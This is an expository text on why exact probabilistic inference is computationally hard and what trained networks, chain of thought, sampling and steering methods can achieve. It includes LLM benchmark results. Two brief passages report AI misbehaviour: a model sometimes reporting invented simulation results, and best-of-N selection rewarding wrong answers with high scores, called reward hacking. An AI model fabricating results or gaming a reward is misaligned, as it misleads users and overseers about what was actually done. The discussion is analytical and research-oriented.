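An agent that stops early may need a degree of belief about a result it hasn't computed. Ordinary probability theory doesn't provide one. For example, whether a formula has an even number of solutions follows from the formula itself, so an ideal reasoner would assign "even" a probability of 0 or 1, but an agent that hasn't finished counting might sensibly assign it 1/2.

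Scott Garrabrant and others proposed a standard for such credences in *Logical Induction* (2016). *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) describes the idea as a prediction market for mathematical statements. Traders buy and sell shares that pay $1 if a statement is true, and the prices serve as the agent's credences. Meanwhile, a theorem prover runs in the background. If it shows that two statements can't both be true, one share in each is worth at most $1 in total, even before either statement is settled. The price of a share can stay strictly between $0 and $1 if nobody can ever prove or disprove the statement.

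The credences meet the standard if no polynomial-time trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Suppose the market considers a new formula each day, and no such trader can predict better than chance whether its number of solutions is even. The prices for "even" must then average 1/2 in the long run. If a fast program could exploit a pattern, the prices would eventually have to reflect it, possibly long before the prover finished counting.

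A guarantee that holds only eventually can come too late for an agent with a deadline. A market that meets the standard would still meet it if its prices were changed on any finite number of days, because a trader can win only a finite amount in that time. Its prices could therefore be nonsense for the first billion days. The standard also sets no limit on how long the agent may take to compute each day's prices.

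## What a trained network can compute

The algorithms in the previous sections do most of their computation after a query arrives, but a neural network does much of its computation earlier, during training, which sets its weights (the numbers that determine its output). Answering a query then takes a fixed and usually small amount of computation, so perhaps training could do the work of adding up probabilities over many possible worlds in advance.

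### Amortised inference

Amortised inference means training a neural network once to output approximate answers to inference queries, instead of computing each answer afresh. The training data can be random states drawn from a Bayesian network by forward sampling. For each state, the neural network receives the values of the observed variables and learns to predict a hidden one, without anyone having to calculate the conditional probabilities it is trained to approximate.

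The neural network can still learn the correct probability because of how training penalises errors. If it gives an event probability q, the usual penalty is −ln q when the event happens and −ln(1 − q) when it doesn't. In the running example, (x1 or x2) and (x2 or x3), x2 is true in 4/5 of the samples that satisfy the formula. The average penalty on these samples is

−(4/5) × ln q − (1/5) × ln(1 − q)

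This is smallest when q = 4/5, which is the exact conditional probability.

Whether training saves computation overall depends on the number of queries. Suppose training takes 10^18 operations and each answer then takes 10^9, while a direct algorithm would take 10^12 per query. After about a million queries, the network will have used fewer operations than the direct algorithm, even counting training. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) cites several earlier studies in which transformers trained for Bayesian inference approximated it.

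The answers are likely to be least accurate for rare evidence. In the rejection sampling example, a billion training samples contain only about 950 patients with all twenty symptoms. Mistakes about those patients barely change the average penalty, so training does little to correct them. The network has to extrapolate from more common cases, and it isn't guaranteed to do so correctly.

### Can weights store the answers?

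Evidence can turn a single model of the world into many different counting problems, so concentrating training on one model does not necessarily avoid the worst case. For example, a model might have n fair coins and, for each pair, a switch that determines whether the clause joining that pair applies. The running example has three coins, with the switches on for the pairs (x1, x2) and (x2, x3) and off for (x1, x3). With 100 coins, there are 4,950 switches and 2^4950 possible settings. For each setting, the probability that every active clause holds is the number of solutions divided by 2^100, and Valiant proved that counting these solutions is #P-complete. No table could hold all the answers, so the weights would have to encode a method for finding them.

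P/poly is a standard model of what a network's trained weights could achieve. It is the class of yes/no problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with an advice string of polynomial length that depends only on the input's length. The advice represents the trained weights. The definition doesn't limit how anyone finds the advice, so it allows for unlimited data and training time. P/poly even contains some undecidable problems. For example, if the input is a string of n ones and the problem is to decide whether the nth computer program halts, one bit of advice for each n gives the answer.

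Even so, PP is probably not contained in P/poly. If it were, then for each size a polynomial-length set of weights would count solutions exactly. These weights might be very hard to find, but we could state the conditions that make them correct. For every formula with variables left, the count must equal the count with x1 true plus the count with x1 false, which is 5 = 3 + 2 in the running example. Formulas with no variables left must get 1 if they are true and 0 if they are false. Weights that meet all these conditions are correct on formulas with no variables, therefore on formulas with one variable, and so on.

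A formula would then have at least s solutions exactly when there are weights that pass the checks for every formula up to that size and give this formula a count of at least s. This statement contains one "there is" followed by one "for every", which places counting at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. By Toda's theorem, a solver for counting can solve every problem in the hierarchy, so the hierarchy would collapse to that level. Most theorists think such a collapse is unlikely. If they are right, no family of polynomial-size networks can count exactly on every formula, however long anyone trains them.

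### One pass through a transformer

A transformer has a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every position in the input combines information from other positions, a step called attention, and then transforms the result. All positions can do this in parallel, so the number of consecutive steps doesn't grow with the length of the input.

The class TC0 describes this kind of computation. It contains the problems that circuits of polynomial size and constant depth can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, each with any number of inputs. A majority gate outputs true when more than half of its inputs are true. These circuits can multiply and divide long numbers and add many numbers at once.

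Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that TC0 circuits can simulate one pass through a transformer with logarithmic precision. Logarithmic precision means that, for an input of n tokens, each number inside the transformer has at most c log n bits for some constant c. A function of c log n bits has a truth table with only n^c rows, so a circuit of polynomial size and constant depth can compute it. Attention also requires summing as many as n numbers, which circuits with majority gates can do in constant depth. The circuit for a fixed number of layers therefore has constant depth.

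Higher precision doesn't help much. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, proved that a transformer stays within TC0 even if its numbers have polynomially many bits. He also notes that a single pass probably can't evaluate every formula, even when given the values of its variables, because this problem is complete for the class NC1, which most theorists believe is larger than TC0. So a single pass may not be enough even to check whether one assignment satisfies a deeply nested formula.

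A network provably can't count over all assignments in one pass. A majority gate counts only the inputs it receives, but MAJSAT is the problem of deciding whether more than half of a formula's 2^n assignments satisfy it, and the input doesn't list those assignments. Allender (1999), in *The permanent requires large uniform threshold circuits*, proved without any unproved assumption that uniform TC0 circuits can't compute the permanent, which Valiant had shown to be #P-complete. The result also covers problems that are hard for PP or #P under reductions simple enough for such circuits to carry out, including MAJSAT under the standard reduction.

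"Uniform" means that one program describes the circuits for all input lengths. Without this requirement, the circuit for each length could have different information built in, like the advice in P/poly. Allender's theorem applies to transformers only if the theorem and the circuit bound for transformers use compatible definitions of uniformity.

In *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022), Merrill and Sabharwal strengthened their bound to DLOGTIME-uniform TC0. This definition requires a program that can answer any question about the circuit's wiring in time logarithmic in the circuit's size. Kinne's *On TC0 Lower Bounds for the Permanent* (2012) states Allender's theorem for the same definition. Together, these results imply, without unproven assumptions, that no transformer with fixed weights and a fixed number of layers can solve MAJSAT in one pass on every input of every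 length.

Kinne's version of the proof shows why constant depth and uniformity matter:

1. Suppose uniform TC0 circuits could compute the permanent.
2. Some problem is solvable in exponential time with a PP oracle but provably needs circuits of size close to 2^n. Under the supposition, it would have a uniform circuit of constant depth, though of exponential size.
3. Each majority gate nearest the inputs takes a vote among exponentially many values. Because the circuit is uniform, a short program can describe these values, so the vote is a PP question. The small circuit supposed in step 1 can therefore replace the gate.
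4. Repeating this for each layer shrinks the whole circuit to polynomial size, which contradicts step 2. If the depth weren't constant, the repeated replacements could make the circuit too large for a contradiction.

The theorem doesn't give the input length at which a particular transformer starts making mistakes. It also applies only to networks that use the same weights for every input length. If developers train a larger network for longer inputs, the new weights act as advice. Chen, Kabanets and Kinne, in *Lower Bounds against Weakly-Uniform Threshold Circuits*, extended Allender's result to circuits whose advice grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. For circuits with polynomial advice, no such theorem is known, even for problems in NEXP. The case against ever-larger networks therefore depends on the conditional argument about P/poly.

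### Chain of thought

A language model can write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before it answers. Each new token takes another pass through the network, and later passes can read the earlier tokens, so the number of consecutive steps is no longer fixed. The model can use the text as working memory and simulate an ordinary computer by writing down what changes at each step. The proofs summarised in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) use this method.

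Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that, with polynomially many chain-of-thought steps, a standard type of transformer can solve exactly the problems in P. A logarithmic number of steps adds much less power and keeps the model within log-space, the class of problems solvable with a logarithmic amount of memory. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that a chain of T steps can simulate any circuit with T gates if the weights can differ for each input length. Polynomially long chains can then solve every problem in P/poly.

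| How the transformer works | Upper limit on its power | Assumption needed to rule out solving MAJSAT on every input |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | Uniform TC0 | None |
| Logarithmically many steps | Log-space | Log-space ≠ PP |
| Polynomially many steps | P | P ≠ PP |
| Polynomially many steps, new weights for each length | P/poly | The polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse |

Koiran and Perifel extended Allender's unconditional theorem to circuits whose depth grows more slowly than log log n. This allows very little extra depth, since log log n is only about 4 for an input of a million tokens. The extra steps also don't have to be text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes transformers that run the same layers repeatedly without writing tokens, and cites proofs that they too can carry out polynomial-time computations.

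A model with an exponentially long chain of thought could go through all the assignments. For 50 variables, at one token per assignment and 1,000 tokens a second, this would take about 36,000 years.

### What training finds

The positive results above prove that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Suppose each input is 50 random bits, and the correct answer is whether 25 particular bits contain an odd number of ones. A small TC0 circuit can compute this. If training has to discover which 25 bits matter, there are about 1.3 × 10^14 possibilities. A guess with one wrong bit matches the correct answer exactly half the time, the same as a guess with many wrong bits. Training normally improves weights in small steps, but here almost nothing indicates whether a step has brought them closer to a solution.

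Training a network on hard counting problems also requires correct answers. An exact counter can provide them only for formulas it can finish counting. Forward sampling doesn't need a counter, but it produces few examples of solutions when they are rare.

A network can be useful without being right on every input. A hospital's diagnostic problems might all come from models with low treewidth, or from a small set of common patterns. The hardness results don't rule out a network that solves all of these problems correctly, but its success on them would be little evidence of how it performs on other inputs.

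### Language models and Bayesian networks

Early experiments show that language models can fail at inference even on problems where complexity theory gives no reason to expect failure. *Reasoning over Uncertain Text by Generative Large Language Models* (Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi, 2024) described Bayesian networks in plain English and asked models for probabilities. The networks had 2 to 10 yes/no variables, with 100 questions for each size. An answer counted as correct if it was within 0.01 of the true probability. Each variable had at most one parent, so the treewidth was 1 and variable elimination would need only a few dozen operations.

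The table gives GPT-4's accuracy. In the last three rows, the model wrote a program and a computer ran it.

| Method | 2 variables | 5 variables | 10 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 44% | 9% | 2% |
| Chain of thought, with worked examples | 78% | 25% | 7% |
| Python code for the arithmetic | 100% | 58% | 7% |
| Python code for forward sampling | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| ProbLog program | 99% | 100% | 96% |

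ProbLog is a programming language with its own inference engine, so GPT-4 only had to translate the description and the question. Ordinary Python helped much less on large networks because GPT-4 still had to work out the right sequence of sums and products. In separate tests, GPT-4 extracted every probability and arrow correctly, so it could read the problem but not organise a long calculation. These results are mainly of historical interest, since GPT-4 dates from 2023.

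### Updating beliefs with and without reasoning

Filbry and colleagues tested newer models on invented scientific problems. In their ProteinWorld environment, a model starts with prior probabilities for eight protein classes and a full mathematical description of six experiments. It chooses experiments, receives the results and outputs updated probabilities. The researchers compared its performance with an ideal Bayesian agent's over 40 runs.

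Without reasoning tokens, all five models tested did badly, even on a version where a formula gives the exact answer. By the end, the models gave the correct class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than the ideal agent did. The TC0 bound doesn't explain this failure, because TC0 circuits can multiply probabilities and divide by their total. More likely, training didn't produce weights that do this calculation in one pass.

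With reasoning turned on, the three models that supported it came close to the exact probabilities, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal agent throughout. Most of the remaining errors were arithmetic slips. The models also often wasted thousands of tokens rechecking correct answers.

More tokens weren't enough for a harder version of the problem, in which the probabilities had no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for a simulation but couldn't run one, and it sometimes reported invented results. When Filbry and colleagues let it run Python, it wrote a working sampling program and matched the ideal agent. This is a realistic use of approximation, but the problem had only eight hypotheses, so the result doesn't show how a model would perform with exponentially many.

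Other tests involved longer or less structured tasks. Filbry and colleagues used a game of 20 Questions to compare each model's beliefs with its own estimates of how likely each answer was. Gemma 4 31B with reasoning stayed mostly consistent for about ten questions. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' belief updates in strategic games became less Bayesian as the interaction went on. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on evidence that arrived over several turns. Larger models did better, but their updates only occasionally matched the correct ones.

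Models can also give contradictory answers when they answer related questions separately. Filbry and colleagues asked for probabilities of connected events, such as a film scoring above two different thresholds, and checked whether someone could use the answers to place bets that guaranteed a profit. This was possible in more than half of the cases for nearly every model and type of test when they asked each question in a new conversation. The rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro when they asked related questions in the same conversation. An agent may therefore need a written record of its beliefs to keep them consistent.

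### Language models and counting

*CombEval* (Zhou, Kuželka and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on counting problems with computer-verified answers. In one example, we must choose five of seven books and arrange them in a row. The five must include the two maths books and the one physics book, with the maths books side by side and to the left of the physics book. There are 6 ways to choose the other two books from the remaining four. Treating the maths books as a block gives 4! = 24 orders, and the block comes before the physics book in 12 of them. The maths books can also swap places within the block, so the answer is 6 × 12 × 2 = 144.

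In a test of 300 problems, each with two wordings, GPT-5.5 answered 93% correctly in the original wording and 95% in the other. It got both versions right 92% of the time, so most of its successes didn't depend on familiar phrasing. Zhou and colleagues also examined 208 of its wrong answers. Some came from misreading a condition and others from classic counting mistakes, such as forgetting that the items in a block can change places, which would give 72 in the book problem.

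Accuracy fell as problems included more objects and more constraints. It also fell when one operation acted on the result of another, even with only ten objects and no constraints. However, Zhou and colleagues limited answers to 4,096 tokens, so the tests don't show what the strongest models could do with much longer reasoning.

These problems are also easier than #P-hardness might suggest. Zhou and colleagues kept only problems that their solver could finish within 2,000 seconds. Any benchmark with exact answers must have a way to compute them, so it tends to exclude the instances that are hardest for existing solvers. A high score shows that a model can apply counting rules or write suitable code, but not that it can solve counting problems that existing solvers can't.

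Researchers have tested more directly whether models do worse on problems from harder classes, although these tests concern finding solutions rather than counting them. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026) compared 12 models on pairs of related problems, one in P and the other NP-complete. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 94.4% of the problems in P and 68.4% of the NP-complete ones. Every model did worse overall on the NP-complete problems, by 9 to 54 percentage points. This fits the theory but doesn't confirm it, because worst-case results don't predict accuracy on a finite set of examples. *SATBench* (2025) found a similar effect of difficulty within one class of problem. An older reasoning model, o4-mini, was 89.4% accurate overall at judging whether puzzles had a solution, but only 78.0% accurate on the hard ones, where guessing would score about 50%.

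Developers can also train models to use solvers. *SAT-RL* (2026) trains them to translate word problems, including counting problems, into formal constraints and pass these to a solver. Ordinary SAT solvers find one solution at a time, so for a formula with a trillion solutions the model would need a dedicated counter such as Ganak.

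## Conditioning and steering a generative model

A language model is a probability distribution over texts, so steering it towards texts with some property is a form of inference. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they generate one token at a time and each token's probability depends on the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of these probabilities.

Conditioning such a model on the beginning of a text is easy, because we can start from the given sentence and let the model continue. Conditioning on the ending is much harder. To sample a text whose last word is "love", we would have to weight each possible first word by the probability that a text starting with it ends in "love". That probability is a sum over all continuations, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^94 continuations of 20 tokens.

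### Conditioning on length

Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove that even a condition as simple as the length of the text can be hard. Their proof turns a formula into an autoregressive model. For the running example, (x1 or x2) and (x2 or x3), the model works as follows:

1. It writes three random bits, which stand for the values of x1, x2 and x3.
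2. If the bits satisfy the formula, it writes an end marker, so the text has length 4.
3. Otherwise, it writes one of two filler tokens at random and then the end marker, so the text has length 5.

Each next-token probability is easy to compute, because the model only has to check one assignment. The text has length 4 with probability 5/8. As in the formula network, this probability is the number of solutions divided by 2^n, so computing it exactly is #P-hard. No polynomial-time algorithm can compute it for every model unless P = PP.

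The same construction shows that finding the most probable text is NP-hard. Each text with a satisfying assignment has probability 1/8, while the filler tokens split the probability of every other assignment into two texts with probability 1/16 each. The most probable text therefore contains a solution whenever the formula has one. Choosing the most probable token at each step can miss the most probable text. Suppose "A" has probability 0.6 and leads to ten equally likely endings, while "B" has probability 0.4 and leads to one. Choosing "A" gives a text with probability 0.06, but the text that starts with "B" has probability 0.4.

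Rejection sampling is exact and doesn't require these sums. It takes 1.6 attempts on average in the running example, but about 10^15 for a formula with 50 variables and one solution. Pachet and Roy's #P-hardness result covers only the sums that an exact left-to-right sampler would need. But any sampler that was fast on all satisfiable formulas would find their solutions quickly, which would imply NP = RP.

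These results don't require a separate model for each formula. A single model could read a formula from its prompt, write random bits and check whether they satisfy it, so the hard cases can come from users' prompts.

The difficulty depends on how much earlier text the model can use. In a Markov model, where each token depends only on the previous few, dynamic programming can condition on length in polynomial time, much like variable elimination on a chain. In the construction above, the fourth token depends on all the bits before it, so an algorithm can't merge different beginnings. Pachet and Roy point out that matching an exact syllable count, rhyming and filling a gap in the middle of a text all involve the same kind of sum over continuations.

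### Why blocking tokens gives the wrong probabilities

Many systems enforce a condition by removing, at each step, every token that would make the condition impossible to meet, then rescaling the remaining probabilities. In the running example, this always produces a solution, but some solutions become twice as likely as others.

| Bits | Exact conditioning | Blocking tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 010, 011, 101 | 1/5 each | 1/4 each |
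| 110, 111 | 1/5 each | 1/8 each |

Three of the five solutions start with 1, so the first bit should be 1 with probability 3/5. But both values can still lead to a solution, so the system blocks neither and the probability stays at 1/2.

*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) describes the same distortion for a ban on the word "bad". Suppose half of a model's texts begin with "not", 90% of these contain "bad", and no other text does. Only about 9% of the texts without "bad" begin with "not". A system that blocks "bad" only when the model is about to write it still begins half its texts with "not", and then has to continue them in unusual ways.

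### Texts that are hard to write from left to right

Training a new model on texts that meet the condition may not avoid these sums, because some distributions are easy to sample as a whole but hard for any autoregressive model to reproduce.

Consider texts such as "The prime factors of 8633 are 89 and 97", but with much larger random primes. A program can easily produce one by choosing two primes, multiplying them and filling in the sentence. An autoregressive model has to write the product first and then factorise it. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, assume that no polynomial-time algorithm can factorise more than 1% of such products once the primes are large enough. They prove that the output of any efficient autoregressive model then has a statistical distance of at least 0.99 from the correct distribution on long enough texts. (A distance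 of 0 means that two distributions are identical, and 1 means that they don't overlap.)

If the sentence gave the primes first, the model would only have to multiply them. A model that writes hidden notes could also choose the primes there before it starts the sentence. But this doesn't help if a user supplies the product and asks for its factors.

*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) proves a more general result, assuming only that one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute, but no efficient algorithm can find an input that produces a given output, except with negligible probability. Such functions make it possible to build a pseudorandom generator, which stretches n random bits into 2n bits that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random ones.

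Each text consists of a pseudorandom generator's 2n output bits followed by the n input bits that produced them. Only 2^n different outputs occur, but an efficient model can't distinguish them from other strings of 2n bits, so it has to spread its probability over nearly all 2^(2n). Its average loss is therefore at least about n bits per text higher than the best possible. If the input bits came first, the output bits would be easy to compute from them.

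Both results are stronger than worst-case hardness, because the model fails on typical texts from the distribution, not just on rare ones. The result of Mazor and colleagues also holds even if the model has different weights for each text length, as P/poly allows, so it applies to every polynomial-size network. Both results still depend on the existence of one-way functions, which would imply P ≠ NP, and nobody has proved either.

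Kim and colleagues prove a related result. Assuming only that P ≠ NP, they show that filtering a model's output can produce a distribution that no efficient autoregressive model matches exactly. In their proof, a model writes a random formula followed by a random assignment, and the filter keeps only the texts in which the assignment satisfies the formula. An efficient autoregressive model that matched this filtered distribution exactly would give a formula positive probability if and only if the formula had a solution, so checking that probability would solve SAT. The proof builds on a 2021 paper by Lin and others. *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) reports that this paper showed some next-token probabilities are NP-hard even to approximate.

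Cao and Vempala's main theorem is more encouraging about next-token prediction. It applies to recurrent networks, which process text one token at a time and carry information forward in an internal state. If training minimises the next-token loss, no small network that examines k consecutive tokens can reliably tell the model's text from the training text. The trained network's size is polynomial in k and doesn't depend on the document's length.

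The theorem allows the trained network a number of computation steps per token that grows exponentially with k, so it does not contradict the factoring example, where a small network can check whether two primes multiply to a given number. The theorem also assumes that training finds the minimum loss for networks of a given size.

### Rewards instead of strict conditions

People often want texts that score well on some measure without losing the model's fluency and variety. A standard way to combine these goals is to choose the distribution q that maximises

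average reward under q − α × KL(q ‖ p)

Here p is the original model and α is a positive number that sets the penalty for moving away from it. KL(q ‖ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average under q of ln(q(x)/p(x)), and it is zero only when q and p are identical. As Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, recall, the solution is the reward-tilted distribution

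p*(x) = p(x) × e^(r(x)/α) / Z

where r(x) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the solution because the quantity to maximise equals α ln Z − α × KL(q ‖ p*), which is largest when q = p*. The reward-tilted distribution is therefore a precise version of the instruction "optimise this reward while staying close to the model".

Suppose a model writes three random bits and receives a reward of 1 if they satisfy the running example and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.72, e^(1/α) is about 4, so each of the five solutions gets about four times the weight of each of the other three assignments. The probability of a solution rises from 5/8 to about 20/23, or 87%. Computing Z exactly is as hard as counting, because here Z = (5 × 4 + 3)/8, and if we knew Z we could solve for the number of solutions.

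Sampling from this distribution is easy, however. We can draw from the original model, always keep solutions and keep other assignments with probability 1/4. This takes at most four draws on average for any formula. But for a formula with 50 variables and one solution, a weight of 4 leaves the probability of finding the solution below one in 10^14. Raising that probability to one half takes a weight of about 2^50, and rejection sampling then needs about as many draws as there are assignments to check in an exhaustive search. Mild steering therefore takes little computation, but steering becomes hard when the reward has to make very rare texts common.

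### Best-of-N and coverage

Best-of-N is a simpler way to use a reward. It draws N answers from the model, scores them and returns the highest-scoring one. If 1% of the model's answers are good and the scores are accurate, best-of-300 returns a good one about 95% of the time. As with rejection sampling, the number of draws needed grows as good answers become rarer.

In practice, the scores come from a reward model, a network that imitates human judgements or some other measure of quality and sometimes makes mistakes. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse how these mistakes interact with coverage. Coverage describes how much probability the base model already gives to the answers we want, and they measure it with the coefficient

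C = the average under π* of π*(y) / π(y)

where π is the base model and π* is the distribution of answers we would like. Lower values of C are better. If π* is the base model restricted to its good answers and these make up 1% of its output, then C = 100.

Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on the base model's answers. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee to come closer to the reward of π* than

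(1/4) × √(C × ε²)

for coefficients of at least 16. With C = 100 and a typical error of 0.02, the unavoidable loss is 0.05 in the worst case. This bound doesn't depend on an unproved assumption, and extra computation can't overcome it, because the missing information is about which answers are really good.

More draws can make the result worse. Suppose one answer in 100,000 is wrong but gets the highest possible score. The chance of drawing such an answer is about 0.3% in 300 draws, but it almost certainly appears in a million, and best-of-N then returns it over thousands of good answers. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

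Huang and colleagues found this pattern on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Best-of-N improved accuracy at first, but accuracy fell as N kept growing, even though the chosen answers' scores kept rising. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, uses rejection sampling that penalises large increases in an answer's probability relative to the base model. Its accuracy didn't fall as N grew, but it can't fully exploit a very high score on a rare answer, even when the score is right.

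### Scoring unfinished texts

Best-of-N uses as much computation on unpromising answers as on promising ones. An algorithm could do better if it could compute the value of each unfinished text, meaning the average of e^(r/α) over the model's possible completions. It could then sample from the reward-tilted distribution one token at a time by multiplying each token's probability by the value of the resulting text and rescaling.

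In the running example with a weight of 4, three of the four assignments that start with 1 are solutions, so the value of starting with 1 is (3 × 4 + 1)/4 = 13/4. The value of starting with 0 is 10/4. The first bit should therefore be 1 with probability 13/23. Computing such values exactly requires counting solutions, so practical systems train a reward model to estimate them.

Sequential Monte Carlo uses these estimates to guide many texts at once:

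1. Extend each of N unfinished texts by one step.
2. Score each of them with the reward model.
3. Draw N texts from this collection, with repetition, favouring those whose scores have risen most.
4. Repeat until the texts are finished, then return one at random.

In the running example with 2,300 texts, about 1,150 start with each bit. After resampling with exact values, about 1,300 start with 1 and 1,000 with 0, which are the correct proportions.

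Zhu and Lu (2026) prove in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* that sampling from the reward-tilted distribution without guidance before the end takes time exponential in the number of steps, T, in the worst case. An approximate reward model doesn't remove this exponential dependence on T unless its Bellman error is small. The Bellman error measures the mismatch between an unfinished text's score and the average score of its one-step extensions.

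If the Bellman error is at most proportional to 1/T, sequential Monte Carlo takes polynomial time. The allowed error shrinks as T grows because errors can multiply across steps. If each of 100 steps is wrong by a factor of 1.1, the combined error can reach a factor of nearly 14,000, but with a factor of 1.01 per step it stays below 3. Longer reasoning therefore requires a more accurate reward model at every step.

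The lower bounds are information-theoretic, so they hold even if P = NP, but they concern algorithms that learn about the model and reward only by sampling and scoring. The polynomial guarantee also requires that no single step change the score by more than a factor of L, which rules out rewards of zero and therefore any strict condition. The bound on running time grows as L^6 × T², so raising L from 2 to 10 multiplies it by more than 15,000.

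Sequential Monte Carlo can also lose variety. Ahmed, Belem and colleagues note in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) that after a few rounds a handful of texts may carry almost all the weight, so most of the survivors are copies of them. An early mistake by the reward model can then eliminate every text that would have led to a good answer. Keeping more texts reduces this risk, but the number needed can grow exponentially.

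### Diffusion models

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, usually to produce an image. People often want to condition it on a measurement, such as a blurred photograph or one with a missing region. Doing so is called posterior sampling, and it can be hard even when the model produces unconditioned images quickly.

Gupta and others proved in 2024 that if one-way functions exist, no polynomial-time algorithm can do posterior sampling for every diffusion model. The idea resembles the factoring example. Suppose a model generates images whose left half encodes a random string s and whose right half encodes f(s), where f is a one-way function. The model can easily generate both halves together, but filling in the left half from the right half alone requires inverting f.

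Some target distributions are easier to sample from. Madhow and colleagues developed a sampler for reward-tilted distributions that works with diffusion models. At each step, plain rejection sampling proposes a next state with estimated log-value v and keeps it with probability e^(v − B), where B is the largest possible log-value across all states. If B is 5 and v is typically near 1, it keeps about 1.8% of proposals. The new sampler replaces B with a baseline learned separately for each state. With a baseline of 1.5, it would keep about 61% of these proposals.

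On a two-dimensional test problem, the new sampler achieved rewards similar to those of best-of-N and rejection sampling, with 7 times fewer model calls than best-of-N and 12.5 times fewer than rejection sampling. On LLaDA, a diffusion model that generates text, it used 20–40% fewer calls than best-of-N.

In exchange for this speed, the sampler produces states with values above the baseline less often than it should, because it can't keep them with probability greater than 1. The guarantee also depends on good value estimates, and it weakens quickly as the reward gets stronger because it multiplies the errors in those estimates by e^(2B)/2, which is about 11,000 when B = 5. The method therefore doesn't solve the hard cases above, where the measurement rules out nearly everything the model would normally produce.

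### Exact inference in a simpler model

Another option is to replace the language model with a simpler distribution whose sums are easy to compute, such as a probabilistic circuit. Ahmed and colleagues use this approach to steer text towards properties such as politeness. A separate network, called a verifier, judges these properties from the whole text.

SConE generates a rough continuation for each likely next token. It then builds a distribution over similar continuations in which the tokens are independent, which makes it easy to compute the average of the vectors that represent them. The verifier is still too complicated to average exactly, so SConE replaces it with a linear approximation around the rough continuation. It uses this to estimate how likely the finished text is to have the desired property, and reweights the candidate tokens accordingly.

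In tests on toxicity, sentiment and topic, more than 95% of the texts met the condition, with no loss of quality as measured by their probability under a language model. The method needs no further training. However, its sums are exact only for the simplified distribution and verifier. As in the variational methods described earlier, an independent distribution misses dependencies between words. A high success rate doesn't show that the texts have the right probabilities, since a system that always wrote the same polite sentence would succeed every time.

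### Training for the task

Training can do some of the work of steering in advance. Kim and colleagues combine training with rejection sampling in a method called GUARD. They first train a copy of the model, a', to approximate g, the original model's distribution given the condition. They then sample from a' until a text meets the condition. Training alone can't guarantee that every text will meet it, because standard fine-tuning never reduces any token's probability to exactly zero.

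If g' is the distribution of the texts that GUARD returns, then

KL(g ‖ a') = KL(g ‖ g') − ln(acceptance rate)

Neither term on the right can be negative, so improving a' limits both the distortion and the number of wasted draws. Suppose one text in 10,000 from the original model meets the condition. Rejection sampling from that model would cause no distortion but would need 10,000 draws on average. If training reduces the divergence on the left to 1.39 (about ln 4), GUARD needs at most four draws on average.

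Kim and colleagues tested GUARD on texts that had to contain particular strings and on stories that had to move from a negative opening to a positive ending. Every text it returned met the condition, and it accepted far more draws than rejection sampling from the original model while staying close to g. Prompting alone produced less varied texts. GUARD's probabilities are not exact, and it needs retraining for each new condition.

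Training itself can go wrong when no network of the chosen kind can represent the target exactly, as may happen with a conditioned distribution. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that the error of next-token training can then grow with the length of the text, even if a much better network exists. If the best network has a squared error of 0.0001 by their measure, training on 1,000-token texts can produce one with an error of around 0.1.

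The training data contain enough information to avoid this growth, but extracting it can be hard. Rohatgi and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no polynomial-time algorithm can always keep the error within a constant factor of the best possible, even for simple models that score each token with a weighted sum of fixed features. With only two possible tokens, a polynomial-time algorithm can reduce the growth by any chosen constant factor, but larger reductions take more computation.

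## Checking a claimed probability and estimating rare failures

An agent that can't compute a probability may still be able to check one that someone else computed. A satisfying assignment is a short certificate that a formula has a solution, but a claim that the formula has exactly five trillion solutions has no obvious certificate, because a list of them would be very long and might leave some out.

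*Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992) showed that a polynomial-time checker can verify such a claim by questioning a more powerful prover. Theorists had generally believed that this questioning could establish little more than an NP certificate can.

### The sum-check protocol

The original protocol was for permanents, and Babai, Fortnow and Shamir adapted it to formulas. Both parties first turn the formula into a polynomial by replacing "a and b" with ab, "a or b" with a + b − ab, and "not a" with 1 − a. These expressions give the right answer when a and b are 0 or 1, but they also have values at other numbers. The running example, (x1 or x2) and (x2 or x3), becomes

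g(x1, x2, x3) = (x1 + x2 − x1x2) × (x2 + x3 − x2x3)

The sum of g over all 8 assignments is the number of solutions, which the prover claims is 5. The first round goes as follows:

1. The prover adds up g over all values of x2 and x3 but leaves x1 as a variable. It sends the result, 2 + x1.
2. The checker confirms that the values at 0 and 1, which are 2 and 3, add up to 5.
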